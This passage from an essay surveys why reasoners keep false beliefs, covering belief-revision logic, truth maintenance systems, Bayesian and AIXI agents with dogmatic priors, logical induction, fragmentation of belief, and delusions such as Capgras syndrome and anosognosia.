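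The theory's standard version also assumes, unrealistically, that reasoners already believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi took a set of beliefs like this to contain what a person is committed to believing, which is far more than she has thought of. In the standard version, the only inconsistent set of beliefs is the set of all sentences, so the theory cannot describe someone who has found a contradiction and is still deciding what to do about it.

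It can also restore beliefs that came only from a discredited source. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Then a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. Under a principle of standard AGM called recovery, he also regains his beliefs in the son and the daughter, though his only evidence for either was the novel.

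Many logicians therefore prefer to work with a belief base, a list of the beliefs a person holds independently, from which their other beliefs follow. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both men learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Until then they had agreed about everything relevant, so nobody could have predicted the difference without knowing the reasons for their beliefs.

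### Keeping a record of reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each conclusion. Another program, the problem solver, draws the conclusions and sends each one to the system along with the statements it came from. The system marks every statement as believed or not believed. When the solver reaches a contradiction, the system follows the recorded reasons back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them.

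de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, attached to each conclusion a label listing the sets of assumptions that support it. One of his motives was finding faults in electronic circuits, where the assumptions are that the individual components work. Suppose that a circuit has three amplifiers in a row, each of which should double the voltage, and that 1 volt goes in.

1. The solver predicts 2 volts after the first amplifier, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. The label on the last prediction lists all three amplifiers.
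2. An engineer measures 6 volts at the end. The system records that the three amplifiers can't all be working. De Kleer calls a combination like this a nogood.
3. The engineer measures 4 volts after the second amplifier. From this reading, the solver can predict 8 volts at the end by assuming only that the third amplifier works.
4. The new prediction also conflicts with the 6 volts, and its label lists only the third amplifier, so the third amplifier is faulty. The predictions of 2 and 4 volts don't depend on it, and they stay.

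The contradiction in step 2 had three possible causes, and it took a further measurement with a voltmeter to rule out two of them. This fits Duhem's argument that a contradiction shows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. Le Verrier, who was studying the planets, had no comparable measurement he could make.

The records also save work. In one of de Kleer's examples, a program must choose 0 or 1 for each of three variables, x, y and z, and run a slow calculation on every choice. A combination fails if the results for x and y match, or those for y and z. Testing all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. Returning to the most recent choice after each failure takes 14, but some of these are pointless, because changing z can't help when x and y caused the failure. A program that records which choices caused each failure, and keeps the results it already has,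 needs only six.

De Kleer was not worried by inconsistency. Classical logic permits a program to derive everything from a contradiction, but he observed that few problem solvers would do so. Conclusions that don't depend on the contradiction remain useful. They are hard to identify, but with his labels a program can easily look them up. It can then keep several incompatible sets of assumptions and work on all of them at once.

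Error correction in these programs is a separate module that a designer can add or remove. De Kleer notes that even the most sophisticated truth maintenance system finds only the solutions that trying every possibility would find, so a program without one is slower but can in principle solve the same problems. The separation is incomplete because the module, which does the bookkeeping of locating and revising errors, can start only after the problem solver derives a contradiction. Detecting an error therefore takes the same inference as everything else the program does.

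A designer can also easily exempt a belief from correction, without any deep understanding of minds. In the amplifier example, nobody listed the voltmeter's accuracy as an assumption, so the program can't conclude that the voltmeter is wrong. If the meter reads low, the program will diagnose a fault in a working amplifier. This is a local failure in an otherwise sound reasoner. But the program handles a narrow task, and it works only because it records the reasons for everything it concludes, a record that a language model's weights don't contain.

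### What it costs to check everything

A reasoner could search all of its beliefs for contradictions instead of waiting for them to turn up. Checking pairs would miss contradictions like the chess player's, in which any two of the three beliefs are compatible. A thousand beliefs make about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three, and a contradiction may involve many more than three beliefs.

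One alternative is to look for a way in which all the beliefs could be true together. If they are built from simple yes-or-no statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", the number of cases to try is finite. Three statements give eight cases, but a hundred give about 10³⁰, which would take a computer some 40 trillion years at a billion cases a second. Faster methods exist, but Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem is what is now called NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer in which all the beliefs are true, but nobody knows a method guaranteed to find one quickly. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that have none known. This difficulty applies to the worst cases, and modern programs often handle practical problems with millions of statements because real problems tend to have a structure that a program can exploit.

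With beliefs about "all" and "some", which belong to first-order logic, time is no longer the only difficulty. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every set of such sentences, whether it is consistent. A systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may never end, and the reasoner may never learn that its beliefs are consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this limit affects databases, which pick up contradictions from typing errors and conflicting sources. Methods for removing them exist, but none guarantees a consistent result.

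This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. A reasoner with unlimited time would find every contradiction that its beliefs imply, but there is no general limit on how long that would take. A reasoner with limited time has to choose where to look, and it will mostly examine the beliefs it is using. Some errors also produce no contradiction to find. The system that counts modulo 111 would pass every consistency check and still report that a farmer with 111 sheep has none.

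### Living with contradictions

In 1965 Makinson described a case in which a careful person seems right to hold inconsistent beliefs. An author has researched every claim in her book and believes each of them. In the preface she admits that the book no doubt contains mistakes, because long books always do. So she also believes that at least one of her claims is false, and these beliefs can't all be true.

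She would be foolish to give up either the book's claims or the preface. Suppose the book makes 300 claims and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 are true is then about 5 per cent, so the preface is almost certainly right. If she withdrew every claim, she would lose about 297 truths to remove about three errors. Because of this paradox, some logicians argue that rational belief revision has to work on inconsistent sets, which standard AGM can't do. Others reply that the probabilities are consistent. On their view, the contradiction arises when we call anything above a certain probability a belief and then expect a person's beliefs all to be true together.

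Either way, her tolerance makes sense because the contradiction involves all 300 claims and the preface, and gives her no reason to suspect page 40 more than page 200. The chess player has only three sentences to doubt and could settle the matter by asking an arbiter. The author is also ready to correct any mistake a reader points out, so she isn't failing at error correction. She would be failing if she used her preface to excuse an error that a reader had already shown her.

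Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write down millions of everyday facts and rules in a logical language. The early plan was to keep all of it consistent. That became unworkable as the collection grew, partly because many statements are true only in a particular setting. For example, Dracula exists in Bram Stoker's novel, but there are no vampires in the real world. By the early 1990s the team had divided the knowledge into microtheories, each a group of statements that share a subject or a set of assumptions, so the novel and the real world could be described separately. Each microtheory is supposed to be internally consistent, but two of them may contradict each other. To answer a question, Cyc uses one microtheory and the more general ones it inherits from.

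Dividing Cyc's knowledge into microtheories keeps contradictions from spreading and reduces the computation needed for checking, since the program never has to compare every statement with every other. But Cyc has no automatic way to determine whether two statements conflict because they belong to different settings or because one of them is wrong. If an engineer puts a false claim about a drug in one microtheory and the chemistry that refutes it in another, Cyc can answer questions from each for years without detecting the contradiction.

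## Can an ideal learner stay wrong for ever?

Contradictions go undetected in Cyc partly because comparing everything in its knowledge base would take too long. Even a learner with unlimited time and no bad habits may never reach the truth. Mathematicians have defined several ideal learners, and whether these correct all their errors depends on their initial beliefs and on what they get to observe.

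### Odds and zeros

The usual theory of ideal learning takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. A Bayesian learner starts by giving every hypothesis a probability, called its prior. After each observation it updates the odds on a hypothesis by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

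Suppose a flat-Earther puts the odds that the Earth is round at one to a million. He then makes a series of observations, each ten times as likely on a round Earth as on a flat one. The first moves the odds to one to 100,000, and after the sixth they are even. Six more bring them to a million to one in favour of a round Earth. Twelve fairly good observations are therefore enough to reverse a very confident belief, provided they are independent, since six sightings of the same ship would count for little more than one.

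If he instead starts by giving a round Earth a probability of zero, it stays at zero however many clues he sees, because ten times zero is zero. If he sees something that is impossible on a flat Earth, applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero, which gives no answer. Statisticians therefore recommend using probabilities of 0 and 1 only for statements that logic alone settles. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace the name of this advice, Cromwell's rule, to Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

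A learner in effect gives a prior of zero to every hypothesis it has never thought of. Le Verrier had never thought of general relativity, so no observation of Mercury could have raised the probability he gave it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses "realizability" for the assumption that the prior gives the truth a nonzero probability. Many proofs that Bayesian learners do well depend on this assumption. A scientist whose hypotheses all fail can invent a new one, but Bayes' rule doesn't describe how.

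### Blaming something else

A learner can obey Cromwell's rule and still hardly change its mind. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2019) applies Bayes' rule to the Duhem–Quine problem of deciding which belief to blame for a failed prediction. In an example with invented numbers, a learner gives a core belief a probability of 0.9 and an independent side assumption a probability of 0.5. The learner then observes something that is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise.

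| Core belief | Side assumption | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.45 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| false | true | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| false | false | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The observation rules out the first row, and the learner scales up the other three so that they add to 1. The probability of the core belief drops only from 0.9 to about 0.82, while that of the side assumption drops from 0.5 to about 0.09. The learner has made no mistake and shown no bias in mostly blaming the belief it was less sure of. If the side assumption had started at 0.99, the core belief would have fallen to about 0.08.

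Gershman cites a study in which some children who thought the Earth was flat heard that it was round and concluded it must be a disc. They accepted the new information and gave up the assumption that "round" meant "like a ball".

This protection works only if dropping the side assumption fully explains the observation. If dropping it gives the observation only a one in ten chance, the probability of the core belief falls to 0.31. Gershman argues that people's everyday theories often do explain observations fully, because people consider only a few causes and expect each to produce its effect nearly every time.

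Repeating the same test doesn't help. A learner who has given up the side assumption already expects the awkward result, so the core belief stays at 0.82 even after a thousand repetitions. But if each new awkward result comes from a test with a fresh side assumption, again with a probability of 0.5, the odds on the core belief halve every time. Its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.69, 0.53 and 0.36, and is below 1 per cent after ten tests. The more general principle is that results count more heavily for or against a hypothesis the less their side assumptions depend on one another, and *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* works out when it holds.

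The exception is a single excuse that covers every failed test. *When Rituals Fail* applies Gershman's account to a rainmaking ritual that brings no rain, which believers may blame on somebody who has broken a taboo. If they need a new culprit after each failure, the whole explanation becomes less likely each time. But they might instead suspect a hidden enemy who spoils every performance. Suppose they began 90 per cent confident in the ritual and thought that, if it worked, there was a 0.1 per cent chance of such an enemy. Their confidence would level off just under 1 per cent, however often the ritual failed. If they had put the chance of an enemy at 50 per cent, it would level off at about 82 per cent. A Bayesian can therefore stay wrong for ever, and fairly confident, if one excuse explains every failure and seemed plausible from the start.

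Some findings suggest that people respond to evidence in roughly this way. In a 2018 experiment by Dorfman, Gershman and two colleagues, people chose between two mines, each of which yielded gold or rocks with a fixed probability. Some heard that a generous tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, others that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. The tycoon never left rocks, so rocks were more informative about the mine when he was around, and people in that condition did learn more from bad results. Gershman also cites work by Weber and Crocker, who found that a stereotype changes more when contradictory facts are spread over many individuals than when they are concentrated in a few. He concedes that people almost certainly don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings. As of 2019, nobody had tested the account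 systematically by first measuring people's hypotheses and priors.

### An agent that avoids the evidence

The rainmakers see the sky whatever they believe, but an agent that chooses its own actions also partly chooses what evidence it will see.

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a prior probability above zero, higher for those with shorter programs. After every observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting distant rewards for less. No computer could run AIXI, but in theory it looks safe from permanent error because it rules out no computable environment in advance.

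Its ancestor, a pure predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, is safe in this sense. On any sequence that a deterministic program can produce, Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of mistakes, and the limit depends on the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. That length varies with the programming language, so the choice of language shapes the prior. This hardly matters for the predictor, because switching languages changes the limit only by a constant.

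Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection, by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior.

1. Choose any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every situation, so long as a computer could follow it.
2. Imagine a trap, an environment that looks exactly like AIXI's usual expectations while the agent follows the policy. After a single departure, the reward is zero for ever.
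3. Give the trap 100 times the weight of all AIXI's usual expectations put together. (Any other large number would do.)

On a scale where the best possible reward is 1, the agent calculates that departing from the policy is worth less than 0.01. If following the policy is worth more than that, the agent follows it. As long as it does, each observation has the same probability under the trap as under the usual expectations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 for ever.

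These odds are much less extreme than the flat-Earther's million to one. A single departure that earned any reward would disprove the trap, but the agent never makes one. It is like a diner who believes that all restaurants but her usual one would poison her. She can eat at her usual one every night for years without learning anything about the food elsewhere.

In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent predicts a series of ones and zeros and earns a reward for each correct answer. If the dogmatic prior locks it into a policy that gets only every third answer right, the agent will do worse than somebody tossing a coin. The agent does learn from what it sees, since AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges on the truth, but it is wrong about actions it doesn't take. A later version of the proof, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to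 other classes of environment.

Correction fails here at the first of its four steps, because the agent never encounters the consequences of its error. A flat-Earther can hardly avoid such consequences, but the trap is designed so that it produces no evidence until the agent triggers it.

The result also holds only if disasters are permanent. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was. In these environments, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually acts as well as possible.

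The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. At odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the trap, the agent would ignore the trap in about one of every 101 draws, and if there were no trap, it would probably soon find out. But exploring can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent designed to explore enough to overcome a bad prior, has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. If the trap were real, the dogmatic agent would be right to avoid it.

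### Is the dogmatic agent intelligent?

An agent that stays wrong is evidence for separability only if it is otherwise competent. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on this measure. An agent that clings to a terrible policy does badly almost everywhere, so it isn't a capable mind with one uncorrected error.

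The measure depends on the choice of prior, so the low score may show only that the agent and the measure use different priors. Leike and Hutter describe a measure that gives heavy weight to an environment in which ordinary AIXI's first action leads to disaster, and ordinary AIXI also scores near the bottom on it. On another measure, an agent that does nothing scores close to the top.

Two of their theorems together provide a better example, though they don't draw this conclusion. The dogmatic prior works for any computable policy, and some computable policies score almost exactly as well as ordinary AIXI. If the prior is built around one of these policies, the agent will score near the top of the original measure. It will also remain almost certain that any departure from the policy means ruin, even in a world where departures are harmless.

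Such an agent is competent and permanently wrong. More thinking won't help it, since AIXI already has unlimited computing power. So this kind of separation is conceivable, and it lasts as long as the policy keeps earning reward. But the error loses the agent very little reward, because its policy is already nearly perfect. Nobody could build the agent, and even the computable policy in the proof is an astronomically large table of the actions that AIXI would take.

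### A mind outside the world

AIXI also has a permanent error that does not come from an unlucky prior. AIXI is not computable, so the computable environments it considers generally exclude any world that contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite the rule it uses to choose actions.

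A technician could rewire AIXI's computer so that it chooses differently tomorrow. AIXI might learn that visits from technicians precede low rewards, but when it plans for tomorrow, it will assume that it will still choose the best available action, because none of its hypotheses allows for anything else. It therefore gives zero prior probability to being changed in this way, even though its main attraction was supposed to be that it had no zero priors.

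The objection also limits what any theorem about AIXI can show about real learners. *Embedded Agency* criticizes AIXI for defining rationality by an agent far bigger than the environment it has to learn about. People and programs are smaller than their world, so they can't hold a complete hypothesis about it, and the truth will normally be missing from their priors. Some guarantees about AIXI's predictions still hold in that case, but the proofs that its actions are good assume that the prior includes the truth (realizability). The dogmatic prior therefore shows how an agent can get stuck, but not how often real agents do.

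*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines the most obvious fix, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions along with its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. The paper reports both positive and negative results.

### Beliefs as prices

Bayesian ideals also leave out the work of thinking. Under the laws of probability, a learner must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of anything that implies it. If some distant digit of pi is a 7, mathematics implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Such a learner could never believe that 222 + 222 = 555, so it can't be used to explain how reasoning corrects such an error.

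Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI describe a reasoner that starts out ignorant and improves. Every day, a slow but reliable process publishes some newly proved theorems. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 on each mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses 70 per cent confidence. Simple computer programs called traders then search for prices they can profit from.

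Suppose the reasoner prices 222 + 222 = 444 at 70 cents and 222 + 222 = 555 at 60 cents. At most one of these can be true. A trader that sells one share of each collects $1.30 and will owe at most $1, so it gains at least 30 cents. If the prices don't change, it can repeat this every day and its winnings will grow without limit.

Traders can also profit from a single bad price. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the reasoner prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks its money until 1 + 1 = 2 is proved, after which every 50-cent share pays $1. In their terms, a trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

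"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm for making a logical inductor. Each day, the algorithm considers more traders from a list of all the efficient ones. It holds each trader to a budget, gives those later in the list less weight, and combines them into a single trader. Then it searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to price changes. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

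Several guarantees follow, each with a proof that describes a trader who would profit if the guarantee failed.

- **Convergence.** The price of every statement eventually settles down. If one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- **Coherence in the limit.** Prices approach $1 for every provable statement and zero for every refutable one, and the rest obey the laws of probability.
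- **Non-dogmatism.** If the reasoner's axioms can't refute a statement, its price doesn't approach zero. If they can't prove it, its price doesn't approach $1.

The trader behind the third guarantee starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents when it drops below 25, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for its dollar. Since nobody can refute the statement, all those shares might pay out. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), non-dogmatic beliefs also make it easier to take in new facts, because the reasoner can accept a statement it hadn't proved and still have coherent beliefs, which avoids the flat-Earther's division by zero.

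A logical inductor can recover even after assigning a true statement a probability of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day and leave the other days unchanged, it is still a logical inductor. A Bayesian learner that ever assigns a true hypothesis a probability of zero can never raise that probability again.

A logical inductor can't believe for ever that 222 + 222 = 555, because ordinary arithmetic refutes it and a trader could profit from any price that stayed above zero. This supports the view that a capable reasoner finds its own mistakes. The protection is weaker for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The price of such a statement could settle at 99.9 cents and stay there, even if the statement was false.

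### What happens before the limit

The theorem about the 23rd day also implies that we could change a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days, so that 222 + 222 = 555 costs 99 cents throughout, and it would still be a logical inductor. Traders who bet against the sum during those days would make a lot of money, but only a limited amount, so they wouldn't exploit the inductor in the required sense. We therefore can't infer what a reasoner believes on any particular day just from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

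Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can calculate deadlines for the prices of any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs. A deadline here is a day after which the price of a provable statement will always exceed a chosen level below $1, such as 99 cents. With deadlines for every such level, anyone could work out whether a given statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for the price to miss a deadline, which would show that no proof exists. One of the two would always happen eventually. But no procedure can decide provability for axioms that strong, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

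The reasoner does better with patterns than with single statements. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of true statements, each much harder to prove than the one before. From some point in the list onwards, a logical inductor will price the nth statement near $1 by day n, long before its proof arrives. Otherwise, traders could make unlimited profits from errors that continued all the way down the list. They can't do that with a single error that the reasoner eventually corrects, however late. A logical inductor must therefore eventually overcome a general failure of error correction, but the theorems put no limit on how long one false belief can last.

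Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. It also doesn't choose actions, and it receives the proved theorems automatically, so it never faces the choice that traps the dogmatic agent.

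## How can a person reason well and keep one false belief?

A person, unlike a logical inductor, can notice that her beliefs conflict only when she thinks of them together, and at any moment she is thinking of very few of them.

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described an example from his own life. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, and Lewis didn't notice this even though he was a distinguished logician. He explained the lapse by saying that his beliefs were in fragments, which guided him in different situations and never appeared all at once. When he finally put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest, so each fragment had been off by about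 45 degrees.

Philosophers call this fragmentation. People store beliefs in groups that they use in different situations and seldom compare.

### An atlas instead of a map

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with Lewis's beliefs would behave. When asked where north is, he points across the street if he's on Nassau Street and along the track if he's on the train. Egan argues that we shouldn't credit him with a single inconsistent set of beliefs, because he never acts as if he thinks the town is geometrically impossible. He acts sensibly in both places, but uses a different map in each. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of a person's beliefs as an atlas, with each situation calling up a page.

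New evidence often corrects only some fragments of a person's beliefs. If it corrected them all, they would grow more alike until the fragmentation disappeared. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power to the house. The friend thought "I'll just go check my email", went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but had applied the news about the power only to the television.

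Egan doesn't think this is always a defect. In an earlier paper, *Seeing and believing* (2008), he argued that a person who forms some beliefs unreliably may be better off keeping them apart, so that they can't mislead the rest of her thinking. But then she also can't use the rest of her thinking to correct them.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose describing a person's mind with a table listing what information she can use in each kind of situation. They imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. If we say she believes the man had a beard, we predict the drawing wrongly, and if we say she is unsure, we predict both wrongly, since she never hesitates. We can predict both correctly with a table that has one row for recognising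 faces and another for describing them.

However, such a table could fit any behaviour if it had enough rows, and it would then explain nothing. Egan, Elga and Rayo all acknowledge this problem and want to limit how finely a theorist may divide up situations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than rival accounts of why people miss what follows from their beliefs, but calls it a crude simplification.

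### When two beliefs meet

Egan doesn't say when a person will compare two beliefs, though he thinks a full theory would have to specify which evidence reaches which fragment. Elga and Rayo (2021) offer a more definite model in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, in which a competent person sees an obvious connection between two sentences when she attends to both, but may miss it at other times. The logician Gottlob Frege understood every rule of the system he had invented, but he didn't see that it led to a contradiction until 1902, when Bertrand Russell described the decisive case in a letter to him.

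The model also covers how thinking repairs fragmentation. Elga and Rayo imagine that Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson can pay £5 for a bet that wins £100 if a long, complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but at first it looks as though it might be true. Watson attends to one small part of it at a time and adds what he notices to every row of his table, until the information in every row rules the sentence out and he declines the bet. But attending to something is a choice, which takes effort and may or may not be worth it. Nothing had ever depended on whether Lewis compared the street with the railway, so he may have been reasonable not to.

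Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make a claim about how the brain stores beliefs, which Elga and Rayo do not. They think the mind automatically removes contradictions within a fragment, but compares beliefs in different fragments only when something activates both. The two fragments then merge, and the weaker belief is lost or moves to another fragment. Fragments mostly correspond to places, so a fact learned in a café is easiest to recall in that café. This theory predicts that Lewis would have corrected his mistake if someone on the train had made him think about the direction of Nassau Street.

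It also describes two ways a false belief could survive such a meeting. The belief may move and come back later, or the person may have many copies of it, so that losing one makes little difference. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that beliefs about oneself may have a copy in every fragment, and they think this is why people rarely give up the belief that they are good or clever.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum rely partly on an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth said that it didn't. Over 90 per cent of the people who got this immediate correction remembered it when asked. Yet 90 per cent of those who saw the correction still referred to the paint or gas in their answers, for example by blaming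 burning paint for the toxic fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that people had stored the claim in one fragment and the correction in another.

Other explanations are possible. The correction left the fire without a cause, and it is hard to answer a question about toxic fumes without one. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on the paint and gas much less when the messages offered a different cause, which suggests that people hold on to a discredited explanation partly because they have nothing to replace it with. *Fragmented and conflicted*, a survey about vision, is also only indirect evidence. It found that many people agree both that we see objects directly and that we don't. Fragmentation could explain this, but so could never having thought about the subject. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't claim to have proved their theory, and they suspect that the truth lies somewhere between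 it and a single connected web of beliefs.

Fragmentation best explains errors that nobody challenges. Lewis gave up his error as soon as he noticed it. But some people keep a false belief even while a doctor is pointing at the evidence against it.

### An illusion that survives a ruler

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. The line with the tails looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both and found them equal.

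Jerry Fodor used this illusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) to argue that perception depends on modules, special-purpose systems that he called encapsulated because they can use only limited information. The module that judges length has no access to what the viewer learned from the ruler, so further thought can't change how the lines look.

Fodor thought that when a person reasons about what to believe, anything she knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. Bendaña and Mandelbaum illustrate this with someone whose beliefs about pop music bear on her beliefs about dinosaurs, because she got both from a man she now considers a liar. Fodor also held that people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. If he was right on both points, no belief can be sealed off the way an illusion is.

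Fragmentation isolates beliefs less than modularity does, because a fragment becomes accessible once something activates it, while a module stays closed however hard the person thinks.

A viewer who has used the ruler believes that the lines are equal, even though one still looks longer, so the illusion isn't itself an example of an uncorrected belief. But if a module keeps producing the same false output, she has to keep discounting it, and someone who couldn't discount it would go on believing that one line was longer. Some theories of delusion propose a failure of this kind.

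### Why irrationality has to stay local

Donald Davidson argued that a mind can't be irrational about everything, because beliefs get their content from their connections with other beliefs. Suppose somebody says there is an oak in the garden, but denies that oaks are trees, that trees grow, and that anyone could bump into one. At some point we should wonder whether he means an oak at all, rather than say he has strange beliefs about one.

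Davidson's 1975 essay *Thought and Talk* argues that a false belief needs a background of mostly true and reasonably connected beliefs, or there is nothing definite for it to be false about. His example is people in antiquity who supposedly believed that the Earth was flat. We think of the Earth as one of several large, solid bodies that circle a hot star, and Davidson asked whether somebody who believed none of this would be thinking about the Earth. The general point is more convincing than the example, which goes too far. A flat-Earther who knows that he is standing on the Earth and that it has seas and mountains surely has enough true beliefs to be wrong about its shape.

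This rules out a person who fails to correct errors on nearly every subject yet still has beliefs on all of them, but not a person with a single persistent error. In a later essay, Davidson described Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos accepts that he ought to believe what all his evidence supports, but he persuades himself that he will pass. Davidson explained this by proposing a boundary in Carlos's mind that keeps the rule away from this belief. He thought that people can believe both something and its opposite, provided that they never put the two together.

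Davidson's boundary is a philosopher's reconstruction, and Carlos is invented. Neurologists have described real patients who make much stranger errors and defend them in conversation.

### The substitute family

People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a spouse or parent. The French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras and his colleague Jean Reboul-Lachaux described the first well-known case in 1923. The delusion can occur in schizophrenia and dementia, and after a brain injury in someone with no history of mental illness.

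Michael Alexander, Donald Stuss and Frank Benson reported one such case in 1979. A 44-year-old man had suffered a severe head injury, and afterwards he insisted that his wife and five children were a second family, almost identical to the first. When an examiner asked whether this was unusual, he agreed that it was unbelievable and said he had tried to understand it but couldn't. The examiner then asked what he would think if someone else told him such a story, and he said he would find it extremely hard to believe.

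This man assessed his claim much as anyone else would. He kept believing it even though he could see that it was improbable, could take another person's point of view, and had noticed that he lacked an explanation.

In 1997, William Hirstein and Vilayanur Ramachandran described another patient, DS, a man of about 30 who had been in a coma after a traffic accident. When he recovered, he could talk fluently and recognise faces, but he said that his father only looked like his father. When Ramachandran asked why anybody would pretend to be his father, DS agreed that this was surprising and suggested that his real father might have hired the man to look after him. On the telephone, he accepted his parents as his parents.

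The difference between the face and the voice is an important clue. Most people sweat very slightly more when they see a familiar face than when they see a stranger's, and electrodes on the skin can detect this. DS showed no such difference. In 1997, Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found the same thing in five other patients with Capgras delusion, as Ellis and Andrew Young had predicted in 1990. Conversely, some people with face blindness can't tell whose face they are looking at, but their skin still responds to familiar ones. DS apparently knew whose face he was seeing but didn't get the feeling that usually comes with recognizing someone.

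### The arm that does not move

Anosognosia for paralysis usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain. The stroke paralyses the left side of the body, and the patient denies that anything is wrong with it. The denial often fades within days or weeks, though it sometimes lasts much longer.

One of Ramachandran's patients told him that she could use both hands. He asked her to clap. She moved her right hand to the middle of her body and stopped, while her paralyzed left arm lay still, and she said that she was clapping. Ramachandran also let patients choose between an easy one-handed task and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, for a larger prize. Patients with anosognosia nearly always chose the two-handed task, so they used the belief that both arms worked to make decisions as well as asserting it.

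Some patients also deny that the paralysed limb is theirs. Edoardo Bisiach, an Italian neuropsychologist, placed a patient's left hand between his own two hands and asked whose hands they were. The patient said all three were Bisiach's. When Bisiach asked if he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm, and that since Bisiach had three arms, he must have three hands. The inference is valid, but the patient used it to extend his mistake when it could have helped him detect it.

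Other observations suggest that the truth is somewhere in the patient's mind. In 2004, Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked stroke patients how well they could do various two-handed tasks, and then how well the examiner could do them in the same condition. Some patients rated themselves as able but thought the examiner would struggle. Elga and Rayo's tables could easily describe this with one row for questions about oneself and another for questions about somebody else.

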